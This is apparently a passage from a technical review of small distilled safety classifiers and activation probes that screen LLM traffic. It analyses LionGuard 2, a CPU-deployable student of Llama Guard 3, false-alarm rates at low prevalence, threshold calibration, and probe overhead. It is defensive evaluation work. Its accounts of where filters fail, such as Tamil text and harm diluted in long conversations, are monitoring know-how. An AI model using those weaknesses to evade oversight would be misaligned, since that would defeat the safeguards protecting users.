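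LLMs often fail this kind of test. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version that does not require the same people to label every text, and used it on 18 LLMs and 20 datasets. The LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 with the best prompting method for each. About 100 items were often enough, twice as many as GovTech had. Omar and colleagues also warn that an LLM can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of annotators, which matters for a filter that serves several ethnic communities.

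### Training texts and severity levels

The three LLMs labelled comments from Singaporean forums and Reddit. Tan and colleagues discarded texts on which the LLMs disagreed, which worked better than a majority vote. If each LLM were right on 90% of yes-or-no labels and their errors were independent, all three would agree on 73% of labels, and about one in 730 of those would be wrong. The true error rate is probably much higher, since LLMs tend to make similar mistakes.

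The final training set had 26,207 texts, of which only 13% were unsafe. It combined 20,333 local comments, 2,098 comments that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as requests to a chatbot, and 3,776 texts from public English datasets. The internal test set had 13,307 more texts. Tan and colleagues separated training and test texts by date, which is closer to real use than the random split in the Bing experiment.

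OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large turns each text into 3,072 numbers. The student is a small neural network with 0.85 million weights, which researchers call a head because it sits on top of a larger model. It has two shared layers and a separate output for each kind of harm. Hate, sexual content, self-harm and misconduct have two levels of severity. A discriminatory remark is level 1 hate, for instance, while a call for violence against an ethnic group is level 2. For these categories the head produces two probabilities:

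p₁ = P(level 1 or higher), p₂ = P(level 2), with p₂ ≤ p₁

If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.3, the text has a 20% chance of being harmless, a 50% chance of being level 1 and a 30% chance of being level 2. An operator can then block level 2 texts and merely record level 1 texts. Every level 2 example also helps to train the level 1 output, which would not happen if the levels were unrelated categories.

One more output classifies the text only as safe or unsafe, and Tan and colleagues use it for their main results. It sometimes contradicts the others. On 1,341 Singlish texts, it flagged about 10% for which no category reached the threshold. For these texts, an operator who has to tell users why the filter blocked their message would have no category to cite.

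### Who labelled the tests

The three LLMs that labelled the training data also labelled the internal test set, so the test measures agreement with those LLMs. RabakBench, a benchmark that Chua and colleagues built from 1,341 Singlish texts and their translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, measures the same thing. Its Singlish labels are the majority vote of the same three LLMs, and the translations keep those labels.

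The table compares LionGuard 2 with the best of the other filters that Tan and colleagues tested. All figures are F1 scores multiplied by 100. Those for the native speakers' test are weighted averages over safe and unsafe texts, so they aren't comparable with the other rows.

| Test | Source of labels | LionGuard 2 | Best other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | The three teachers | 77.0 | 57.1 |
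| RabakBench, Singlish | The three teachers | 88.1 | 69.6 |
| Native speakers, Chinese | People | 85.0 | 82.6 |
| Native speakers, Malay | People | 81.4 | 73.1 |
| Native speakers, Tamil | People | 41.1 | 62.9 |
| BeaverTails, English | People | 73.7 | 76.4 |
| OpenAI's moderation test, English | People | 70.5 | 82.2 |

LionGuard 2 leads by about 20 points on tests labelled by its own teacher models, but on tests labelled by people it leads by much less or falls behind. This is partly because the two English tests are unrelated to Singapore. The native speakers' test is the fairest of the seven because local people wrote and labelled the texts, but it has only 391 cases. A lead of 2.4 points on the 117 Chinese cases could easily be due to chance.

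RabakBench also puts some of the competing filters at a disadvantage. About 22% of its Singlish texts came from automated attacks designed to find mistakes by five filters, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The five included LionGuard 2's predecessor but not LionGuard 2 itself.

The F1 scores are also hard to interpret because 76.6% of RabakBench texts are unsafe. A filter that flagged every text would have a precision of 0.766 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 86.7. LionGuard 2 scores only 1.4 points more on Singlish. Its score of 88.1 is consistent with finding 80% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagging 5% of safe ones, or with finding 95% and wrongly flagging 68%. Only the first of these filters would be usable, so an operator needs the false-positive rate as well as F1.

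Newer filters now score about as well as LionGuard 2. Chua and colleagues later tested two open models, Qwen3Guard, which has eight billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 20 billion and applies whatever written policy it is given. Qwen3Guard averaged 82.3 over the four languages and gpt-oss-safeguard averaged 81.7, compared with 80.2 for LionGuard 2. Neither of the newer models was trained specifically on Singaporean comments. LionGuard 2 is much smaller and still scores higher on Singlish, but its Tamil score lowers its average.

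### Comparing the embeddings

Before settling on OpenAI's embedding, Tan and colleagues trained the same head on six different ones. These are the F1 scores:

| Embedding | Internal test | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 77.0 | 88.1 | 87.8 | 78.4 | 66.6 |
| Cohere multilingual v3 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 60.9 | 56.4 |
| Cohere v4 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 38.9 | 3.8 |
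| BGE-M3 | 63.2 | 51.9 | 65.1 | 60.6 | 51.0 |
| Snowflake Arctic v2 | 64.3 | 44.6 | 55.0 | 45.4 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (as printed) | 87.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 | 60.9 | 56.4 |

The Qwen3 row is almost certainly wrong. Its Chinese, Malay and Tamil scores are identical to those of Cohere v3. Its score of 87.2 on the internal test is ten points above OpenAI's, although the text describes OpenAI's embedding as the best. The version that Tan and colleagues published in conference proceedings in November 2025 has the same figures. Anyone considering the Qwen3 embedding would need to run the comparison again rather than rely on this row.

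The paper's main results also give LionGuard 2's Chinese and Malay scores, but swapped. The order in the table above is probably right, judging by the scores for LlamaGuard 4, a safety model from Meta. Chua and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark and found scores of 54.2 in Chinese and 65.9 in Malay. Tan and colleagues report almost the same two figures with the languages swapped.

OpenAI's embedding is clearly the best of the other five, but its lead over Cohere v3 varies from 4 points on the internal test to 24 on Singlish RabakBench. The threshold, which was 0.5 for all the classifiers, may explain some of this variation. The head trained on data that was 13% unsafe, so it gives low scores to doubtful texts. If RabakBench differed from the training data only in having more unsafe texts, a text that scored just 0.04 there would be more likely unsafe than safe. A threshold of 0.5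 especially hurts an embedding that leaves many texts in doubt. Choosing a threshold for each embedding would show how much of the gap remains.

### A pilot against a fine-tuned LlamaGuard

In an earlier pilot on about 31,000 Singlish sentences, Tan and colleagues compared their approach with fine-tuning larger models. One was LlamaGuard-3-8B, an LLM that Meta trained as a safety filter. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones.

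| Classifier | Internal test | RabakBench, Singlish | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embedding and head | 82.9 | 85.8 | 60 seconds on a CPU |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B, fine-tuned | 82.1 | 89.8 | 16 hours on an A100 GPU |
| Snowflake Arctic v2, fine-tuned | 74.1 | 67.3 | 3 hours on a T4 GPU |

On the internal test, the embedding classifier and LlamaGuard scored about the same. On RabakBench, LlamaGuard scored four points higher. With 1,341 texts, scores of this size have a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The 60 seconds seem to cover only training the head. Computing the embeddings for 31,000 sentences of 30 tokens each would take about an hour at the speed Tan and colleagues report, but an operator has to do this only once.

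Without fine-tuning, LlamaGuard-3-8B scored 55.2 on the same Singlish texts. Fine-tuning added almost 35 points, far more than the difference between the fine-tuned LlamaGuard and the embedding classifier. Some of the gain came from learning Singlish, and some from learning how GovTech's teachers apply its categories.

Fine-tuning also seems to have helped the Arctic embedding model, which scored 67.3 here but only 44.6 when Tan and colleagues left it unchanged. The training data differed, so the comparison is rough. Even after fine-tuning, Arctic scored much lower than OpenAI's unchanged embedding.

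### What a frozen embedding can pass on

An embedding is frozen when training changes only the head. If the embedding model gives two texts nearly the same numbers, the head has to give them nearly the same score, even if one is a threat and the other a joke. More training data cannot fix this, because the distinction is missing from the head's input.

The embedding model lets the head label texts in languages that were rare in its training data. LionGuard 2's training data contained no Chinese, Malay or Tamil except for words mixed into Singlish. It still scored 87.8 in Chinese and 78.4 in Malay, because the embedding model places many harmful texts in those languages near similar ones in Singlish. Small changes in spelling also have little effect on LionGuard 2. When Tan and colleagues added random typing errors, capitals and punctuation to the Singlish texts, its score fell by 1.5 points,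 compared with almost 12 for OpenAI's moderation service.

LionGuard 2 did much worse on Tamil. Its RabakBench score fell to 66.6, a larger drop between languages than Bing's students showed with their better embedding. It classified only 40.7% of the native speakers' 108 Tamil cases correctly. Two-thirds of those cases were unsafe, so flagging every case would have been correct 66.7% of the time.

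OpenAI's embedding model seems to place Tamil far from the other languages. Chua and colleagues used it to compare 20 Singlish texts with human-checked translations. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. It averaged 0.73 for Malay and 0.67 for Chinese, but 0.31 for Tamil. A boundary the head learned from Singlish is therefore unlikely to separate Tamil texts correctly.

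High similarity between translations does not guarantee accurate classification. In all three languages, the Arctic embedding places translations closer to the English sentences than Cohere's embedding or BGE-M3 does, but its F1 scores are among the lowest. An embedding can match translations well and still put a harmful text close to a harmless one on the same subject. The classifier head needs those two texts to be far apart, so an operator has to test an embedding on the actual labels.

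Poor translations in the benchmark could also lower the Tamil score. GPT-4o mini translated RabakBench, and if it softened an insult, the translation would still have the label "unsafe". This probably isn't the main cause, because Qwen3Guard scored 83.3 on the same Tamil texts.

Tan and colleagues tried to improve the Tamil results by having GPT-4o mini translate training texts, but the scores fell. A head trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on Tamil RabakBench. Adding Malay and Tamil translations lowered this to 23.1, and training on Tamil translations alone gave 21.2. After reading some of the translations, the researchers suspected that the LLM had lost the toxicity or got the context wrong, which would have trained the head to associate harmless Tamil sentences with harmful labels.

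### Local comments and public data

Apart from the embedding, the source of the training texts affected the whole system's performance more than anything else Tan and colleagues varied. The average F1 was 80.3 after training on Singaporean comments alone, 45.3 after training on public English datasets alone, and 81.5 after training on both.

The comparison favours local data because most of the tests are Singaporean and the final training set has about six times as many local texts as public ones. If the experiment used those same texts, some of the 35-point gap may come from quantity. But quantity is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because some public datasets made the results worse. Tan and colleagues left out three of them, including one with 33,416 exchanges between people and LLMs, after finding that adding the wrong data could lower F1 by as much as 30%.

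Public data added only 1.2 points on average, but it helped much more in Tamil. Adding enough public English text to make up 15% of the training set raised the score on Tamil RabakBench from 50.9 to about 66.5, and the score on another test of toxic Tamil from 30.0 to 71.5. An operator who dropped the public data because of its small average gain would have lost much of the filter's ability to detect harm in Tamil. Tan and colleagues don't explain the improvement. Standard English may be closer to Tamil in the embedding than Singlish is, or the public texts may contain kinds of harm that are rare in forum comments.

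### Long conversations

These results come mostly from comments and single requests, so they are weak evidence of how well a classifier would handle conversations with dozens of turns, where it can miss a short harmful passage.

Many embedding models compute one vector for each token and average them. If a conversation has n tokens, m of them harmful, its embedding is

e = o + (m/n)(h − o)

where h is the average vector of the harmful tokens and o is the average of the others. Take a harmful request of 30 tokens in a conversation of 3,000. Suppose a logistic regression would give the request a probability of 98% by itself and the rest of the conversation 1.8%. For the whole conversation it gives 1.9%. Real embedding models do better than this, because each token's vector also depends on the surrounding text, but they still have to fit everything into one list of numbers.

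Some embedding models also have much tighter input limits than Gemini Embedding 2. One of the later LionGuard versions uses EmbeddingGemma, a 2025 embedding model. LM Studio's *EmbeddingGemma* page lists its limit as 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words.

The filter could instead embed each turn separately and flag the conversation if any turn scores high. This avoids the dilution but causes more false alarms. With a false-positive rate of 1% per turn and independent errors, the filter would flag 33% of harmless 40-turn conversations. It could also miss a request spread over several innocent-looking turns. Activation probes face similar difficulties with long contexts.

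### Speed and changing suppliers

Tan and colleagues report that the embedding step handles about 250 tokens a second and the head about 15,000, for a combined speed of about 300. That can't be right if each text goes through one step after the other. The combined speed would be

1 / (1/250 + 1/15,000) ≈ 246 tokens a second

The error is small, but the calculation shows that the embedding takes more than 98% of the time, so a smaller head would make almost no difference. At this speed, checking a 500-token answer takes about two seconds, which a user would notice. Tan and colleagues point out that batching texts or storing their embeddings would raise the throughput.

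The choice of embedding also makes the filter dependent on OpenAI. If OpenAI changed or withdrew text-embedding-3-large, GovTech would have to train a new head. At OpenAI's list price, embedding 26,207 texts of 100 tokens each would cost only about 34 cents, and training the head takes less than two minutes.

A new version of an embedding needs to be tested in every language the filter covers. Cohere's v4 embedding did worse than v3 in every column of the comparison, and its Tamil score fell from 56.4 to 3.8. An operator who upgraded to v4 and checked only English or Singlish would have seen a loss of about three points and could have missed that the filter no longer worked in Tamil.

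GovTech has changed embedding suppliers more than once. Its *LionGuard* page for the first version lists an English embedding from BAAI, a Chinese research institute, with a simple linear classifier. Its *LionGuard* demonstration page now offers three later versions. LionGuard 2 uses OpenAI's embedding, LionGuard 2.1 uses Google's gemini-embedding-001, and LionGuard 2-lite uses EmbeddingGemma. GovTech last updated all three models on 18 November 2025, according to its *LionGuard 2* collection.

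The lite version reduces the dependence most. It uses EmbeddingGemma, an open model with 300 million parameters that Google DeepMind's *EmbeddingGemma* documentation describes as small enough for laptops and phones. An operator can keep a copy and run it indefinitely without sending users' messages to an outside company. The demonstration page gives no accuracy figures for the three versions, so an agency choosing between them would need to test them on its own texts, in each language its users write.

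## A safety filter for ordinary processors: false alarms when harm is rare

An operator who runs a filter on its own computers doesn't depend on an outside supplier, but most safety models need a graphics processor to answer quickly. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) at Quickium, a Brazilian technology company, try to remove that need. They had a large safety model label about 97,000 prompts and trained six much smaller models to copy it. They also set aside 600 harmless prompts to measure false alarms. When harm is rare, the false-positive rate largely determines what share of a filter's flags are correct.

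### A guard model as the teacher

The teacher is Llama Guard 3 8B, the Meta safety model that GovTech fine-tuned in its pilot. Guard models like this check a message against a list of hazards and output "safe", or "unsafe" and the hazard's code. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose Llama Guard 3 8B because it had the highest macro-F1 and the fewest false alarms of the guard models they compared. They left out models above eight billion parameters because their 8-gigabyte graphics card could not run them efficiently. Labelling all the prompts took about eight hours.

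The prompts came from 24 public datasets, and the seven categories include physical harm, self-harm, harmful advice and non-violent crime. A prompt that fits none of them counts as safe. About 68% of the training prompts were safe, and only about 1,300 were about self-harm. The researchers also corrected two recurring errors in the teacher's labels. They added the privacy category to 1,711 synthetic texts containing personal details, and relabelled or dropped about 240 prompts that the teacher had labelled safe although their source contained only harmful requests.

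None of the six students uses a frozen embedding, so the results don't directly test the kind of classifier used for Bing and in Singapore. The simplest student is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which are counts of words and short letter sequences, weighted to favor rare ones. It treats synonyms as unrelated features. TextCNN and BiLSTM are neural networks with about four million weights that learn word representations from scratch. MiniLM and DistilBERT are small fine-tuned text models, like Pangakis and Wolken's students. The largest student is Qwen2.5-0.5B, an LLM with half a billion parameters, which was trained to write the verdict as text.

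The teacher labelled none of the 6,361 prompts in the test set. For the 5,761 harmful prompts, the researchers converted each public benchmark's categories into their seven. A student can therefore score higher than its teacher by correctly labelling prompts that the teacher gets wrong, which was impossible on GovTech's internal test. The comparison slightly favours the teacher, because the researchers had used the same benchmark to choose it.

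### Similar scores on harmful prompts, different false-positive rates

The table gives results for two groups of harmful prompts and for the 600 harmless ones, with 95% intervals in brackets. The "clean" group has 1,176 prompts from AILuminate, an industry benchmark, and the "adversarial" group has 3,000 prompts with hostile phrasing. Each classifier's label came from a score threshold of 0.5 or, if it outputs its verdict as text, from that text.

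| Classifier | Macro-F1, clean | Macro-F1, adversarial | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% (9.0–14.0) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3) |
| DistilBERT | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8) |
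| MiniLM | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8) |
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5) |
| BiLSTM | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 20.3% (17.2–24.0) |
| TextCNN | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 (0.475–0.526) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5) |

On the clean prompts, the TF-IDF student comes closest to the teacher, with a macro-F1 of 0.529 against the teacher's 0.556. But it flags 25.2% of harmless prompts, about five times as many as the teacher. Macro-F1 doesn't measure these false alarms because both groups of prompts used to compute it contain only harmful ones. Excessive flagging lowers the score only when the student adds a wrong category to a harmful prompt. An operator who hadn't tested on harmless prompts might have chosen TF-IDF over DistilBERT.

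The Qwen student flagged 23 of the 600 harmless prompts and its teacher flagged 29. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues present the student's result as a real advantage over both versions of Llama Guard, but the intervals separate the student only from the smaller version. The six-prompt gap is weak evidence that the student raises fewer false alarms than its teacher.

A filter that only has to block or pass prompts doesn't need the exact category. If a flag in any category counts, the teacher caught 73.6% of the harmful prompts, the Qwen student 70.8% and DistilBERT 77.1%. The teacher's misses are consistent with other tests. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and *TRACE* (2026), which compares 18 guard models, puts Llama Guard 3 8B among those that miss harmful content considerably more often than they flag safe content. GPT-4 had the opposite bias on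 most of the social science tasks.

The category scores depend on how well the researchers converted the benchmarks' categories into their own, which they did not check against human judgement. The clearest case is harmful advice, where the teacher's F1 was only about 0.20 on the full benchmark and the students did no better. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute this to the category's definition because models of very different sizes all failed. However, the students learned the category from the teacher, so their failure isn't independent evidence, and poorly converted test labels would produce the same pattern. Block-or-pass results are less affected because they only require the benchmark prompts to be harmful.

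### Weighting rare categories

With so few examples of self-harm, a student can get a low training loss while almost never predicting it. The researchers therefore gave the positive examples of each category extra weight in the neural students' training. If a category has n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the weight is

w = √(n₋ / n₊), with a maximum of 12

and the student minimises the total of

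−[w · y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

For self-harm, 1,300 positives among 97,000 prompts give a weight of about 8.6.

The weight changes what a score of 0.5 means. Suppose a share η of similar prompts belongs to the category. The average loss is then lowest where

p / (1 − p) = wη / (1 − η)

so p passes 0.5 as soon as η passes 1 / (1 + w). With a weight of 8.6, the student flags a prompt for self-harm if the chance is above roughly 10%. In effect, weighting lowers the threshold for rare categories.

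To measure how much this helped, the researchers trained TextCNN with and without the weights:

| | With weights | Without weights |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, clean prompts | 0.422 | 0.251 |
| F1 on self-harm | 0.573 | 0.196 |
| Recall, any category | 0.487 | 0.260 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 16.7% | 9.0% |

Removing the weights lowered macro-F1 by 0.171 and recall by 0.227, and Da Cruz Filho and colleagues call weighting the only decisive part of their recipe. But they kept the threshold at 0.5 with and without the weights, so removing them also made the decision rule much stricter in effect. Lowering the unweighted student's threshold might have recovered much of the loss. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of space launchers, moving the threshold worked about as well as other corrections for rare classes, without changing the predicted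 probabilities. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports that a related correction, adding artificial examples of the rare class, distorts the probabilities more as more examples are added.

Weighting may have done more than move the threshold. If an operator ignored a random 46% of the weighted student's flags, its false-positive rate would fall to 9.0% and its recall to 26%, almost exactly the unweighted student's results. Raising the weighted student's threshold should do better than ignoring flags at random, and so better than the unweighted student. But with only 600 harmless prompts, both false-positive rates are uncertain by two or three points.

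The ablations also come from a single random seed. TextCNN's macro-F1 on the clean prompts was 0.451 in the main comparison and 0.422 in the ablation, so the result seems to vary by about 0.03 between training runs. Removing the weights changed the score by far more than that, but the other changes had smaller effects. Removing the corrections to the teacher's labels raised macro-F1 by 0.021, and adding 22,000 prompts whose licences forbid commercial use raised it by 0.005. A company can probably leave out the restricted data without losing much, but confirming this would take several more training runs.

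### Speed without a graphics processor

On a six-core desktop processor, the median time per prompt was 0.4 milliseconds for TextCNN, 1.1 for TF-IDF, 7.6 for MiniLM, 24.5 for DistilBERT and 128 for the Qwen student. Limiting the computer to two virtual cores raised DistilBERT's time to 28 milliseconds and Qwen's to 179. At 24.5 milliseconds per prompt, DistilBERT could screen about 3.5 million prompts a day on one desktop. The researchers did not time the teacher on this hardware.

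The Qwen student's speed and accuracy figures come from different versions of the model. The researchers timed a compressed version that stores each weight in eight bits, and compression lowered its macro-F1 on the clean prompts from 0.503 to 0.467. They don't report the compressed version's false-positive rate, so an operator can't assume that it flags only 3.8% of harmless prompts.

### Precision depends on prevalence

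The Qwen student's precision on the whole test set was 0.994. This is weak evidence of its precision on live traffic, because about 91% of the test prompts were harmful. A filter that flagged everything would have had a precision of about 0.91.

Let π be the prevalence of harmful prompts, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Out of N prompts, πN are harmful and the filter correctly flags πNR of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it wrongly flags (1 − π)NF of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

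precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The next table applies this to the three classifiers for which the study reports recall, assuming their recall and false-positive rates stay the same as in the test.

| Share of prompts that are harmful | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Teacher | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.6% (the test set) | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 94.9% | 93.8% | 88.2% |
| 10% | 67.2% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
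| 1% | 15.7% | 13.3% | 7.0% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.05% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a million prompts contain 1,000 harmful ones. The Qwen student finds 708 of them and raises about 38,300 false alarms, so 98% of its flags are wrong. DistilBERT finds 63 more harmful prompts but adds about 65,000 more false alarms, more than 1,000 for each extra find. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues consider DistilBERT the best compromise between quality and speed, giving little weight to false alarms. TF-IDF would do worse still, with a precision of only 0.4% even if it caught every harmful prompt.

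*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same effect with phishing emails. Its fine-tuned BERT had a precision of 0.992 when about half the emails were malicious, but only 0.707 at the same threshold when 2% were. The drop would have been much larger if the false-positive rate had not been as low as 0.8%.

Harm in real chat traffic can be rarer than one in 1,000. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an initial estimate that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking or intent and 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At ChatGPT's June 2025 volume, 0.05% would be about 1.3 million messages a day. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.8% of the other messages would produce about 100 million false alarms a day.

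Security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect network break-ins, because almost all the activity they examine is innocent.

A precision of 1.8% may be acceptable if an LLM rechecks the flagged prompts, since the filter has already ruled out 96% of the traffic, but it would be a poor basis for blocking. If false alarms were independent, someone who sent 20 harmless prompts a day would have a 54% chance each day of having at least one blocked. An operator also cannot use the number of flags to estimate prevalence without correcting for classifier error, because the filter would flag 3.9% of prompts when only 0.1% were harmful.

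### Raising the threshold

At a prevalence of one in 1,000, a filter with the Qwen student's recall would need a false-positive rate of about 0.07% for half of its flags to be correct. That is less than a fiftieth of the rate the researchers measured. Raising the threshold would lower the false-positive rate but also reduce recall.

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues report no results for other thresholds. Their tuning set contained no harmless prompts, so choosing a threshold on it would have favored whichever one flagged the most prompts. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured the trade-off between catching harmful prompts and raising false alarms. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a much larger model than any of these student models, as a safety classifier and tested it on ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot. The last three columns of the table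 apply their results to a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful.

| False-positive rate | Recall | Harmful prompts found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.859 | 859 | 49,950 | 1.7% |
| 3% | 0.773 | 773 | 29,970 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.630 | 630 | 9,990 | 5.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.401 | 401 | 999 | 28.6% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% removes 98% of the false alarms, but the filter then finds fewer than half as many harmful prompts, and most of its flags are still wrong. ToxicChat was also one of the easier tests. Average recall across nine benchmarks was only 0.198 at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

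The threshold may have to be extremely high. Suppose a student gives a single, accurate probability of harm for the training corpus, where 32% of prompts are harmful, and live traffic differs only in having one harmful prompt per 1,000. A live prompt that is equally likely to be harmful or harmless would then score

odds = (0.32 / 0.68) × 999 ≈ 470, or a probability of 0.998

At the default threshold of 0.5, the student would flag live prompts even when their chance of being harmful is only about 0.2%. Few classifiers produce scores accurate enough near 1 for an operator to set the threshold at 0.998 by calculation alone, and class weights distort the scores further. Measuring false alarms on harmless prompts is a more reliable way to set the threshold.

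More recent filters still have this trade-off. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained partly on the probabilities of a larger teacher model, which is distillation in the strict sense. It uses 3.2 billion of its 28.7 billion parameters for each token. It caught 88.6% of harmful requests at a 10% false-positive rate and 78.6% at a 5% rate. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, only 0.9% of flagged requests would be harmful at the 10% rate, and 1.5% at the 5% rate. These shares would probably be higher on ordinary chat, because the test deliberately includes borderline harmless requests. Ovalle and colleagues advise operators to treat a threshold of 0.5 as a starting point and choose their thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

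Their results also show why F1 is a poor guide to choosing a filter. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general-purpose LLM, had almost the same F1 on requests as the distilled classifier (88.5% against 88.8%). But at a 5% false-positive rate, DeepSeek caught only 46.6% of harmful requests, while the distilled classifier caught 78.6%. The LLM reasons before it answers, and its scores are close to 0 or 1, so a higher threshold can't easily separate its mistakes from its correct flags. Chegini and colleagues saw the same problem when they let their fine-tuned classifier reason first. On ToxicChat, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 0.630 to 0.273, although its overall accuracy rose.

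When asked to state a probability in the phishing experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, while the fine-tuned BERT produced 1,176. An operator can't place a threshold between two emails with the same score. A small student model may therefore be easier to adjust than its teacher LLM, even if it is less accurate overall.

### Choosing harmless prompts for the test

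The 3.8% false-positive rate may overstate the rate on ordinary traffic, because the researchers favoured harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about killing a computer process. Guard models usually raise more false alarms on such prompts than on ordinary ones. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of one filter flagged between 6% and 15% of harmful-looking but harmless queries, compared with 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless queries from real traffic. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a version of Llama Guard rejected 2.2% of 1,000 harmless prompts that looked harmful and 1.4% of 805 ordinary prompts. If the Qwen student's false-positive rate fell to a third of its test value, its precision would rise from 1.8% to 5.3% with one harmful prompt in 1,000.

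The rate could also be too low, because the 600 prompts came from some of the same datasets as the training prompts, so the students had already seen similar harmless text. Live users write about subjects and in styles that those datasets don't cover. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* that TF-IDF classifiers matched larger models at recognising attacks from sources they had trained on but did badly on attacks from other sources.

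A test with 600 harmless prompts is also too small to measure the rates an operator needs. The interval for the Qwen student's false-positive rate, 2.3% to 5.3%, corresponds to a precision between 1.3% and 3.0%. Even a filter with no false alarms in 600 prompts could have a true rate of up to about 0.5%. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n prompts is (1 − F)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/F. An operator would therefore need about 4,200 harmless prompts with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.07%.

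*BACGUARD* (2026) describes a filter for web applications that blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests. The reported upper limit on its false-positive rate is 0.22%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a filter with that false-positive rate and a recall of 0.7 would have a precision of only 24%.

Harmless examples can also set the threshold. Bista and colleagues used conformal calibration, which ranks each new item against a set of n harmless ones that played no part in training. If k of those score at least as high as the new item, its rank value is

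p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

The filter flags an item if p is no greater than the operator's limit on the false-positive rate. For example, with 2,000 harmless emails and a limit of 1%, it flags a new email only if at most 19 of the harmless ones score at least as high. If the harmless examples and future harmless items come from the same kind of traffic, the expected false-positive rate stays within the limit, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

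With Claude Sonnet 4 and a 1% limit, this method reduced the false-positive rate to 0.8%, compared with 4.0% for a threshold chosen on ordinary validation data. Recall fell from 0.938 to 0.875. With GPT-4o, the false-positive rate fell from 1.5% to 0.1%, but recall fell from 0.887 to 0.564. GPT-4o's scores were coarse, so the nearest available threshold was much stricter than necessary.

With n harmless prompts, the smallest possible p is 1 / (n + 1), so 600 prompts can't support a limit below about 0.17%. A limit of 0.07% needs at least 1,400, and with just that many, the filter would flag only prompts that score higher than all of them. Several thousand would make the threshold more stable.

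An operator can collect these prompts from its own traffic with little effort. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 10,000 contains about ten harmful ones. Reviewers only need to read the few hundred prompts with the highest scores and remove the harmful ones, since only the top of the ranking affects a strict threshold. The operator has to repeat this whenever the student changes or users start writing about something new.

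## Gemini and Beam: classifiers that read the chatbot's own activations

The students described so far all make an extra pass over the text, whether to compute an embedding, run a small language model or count words. An activation probe instead uses numbers that the chatbot has already computed to answer, so running it on every conversation takes very little extra computation. However, each probe works with only one chatbot.

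### Features that come free

An LLM passes a text through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the token in its context. A probe is a small classifier that takes the activations from one layer, often near the middle of the stack, as its input. It is trained in the same way as an embedding classifier, on labelled texts and with the same loss.

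In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI describe a probe for Beam, the company's LLM. The probe needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token. Beam uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token, which takes roughly 46 billion operations, so the probe adds less than 0.002% to the computation.

The overhead is higher in practice, because the server has to move the activations and hold back each token until its score arrives. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing one of Beam's graphics processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor cut the output loss to 0.6%. Running many probes at once need not add much more overhead. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) ran 1,000 very small classifiers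 alongside a nine-billion-parameter model and kept 97–98% of the model's normal throughput.

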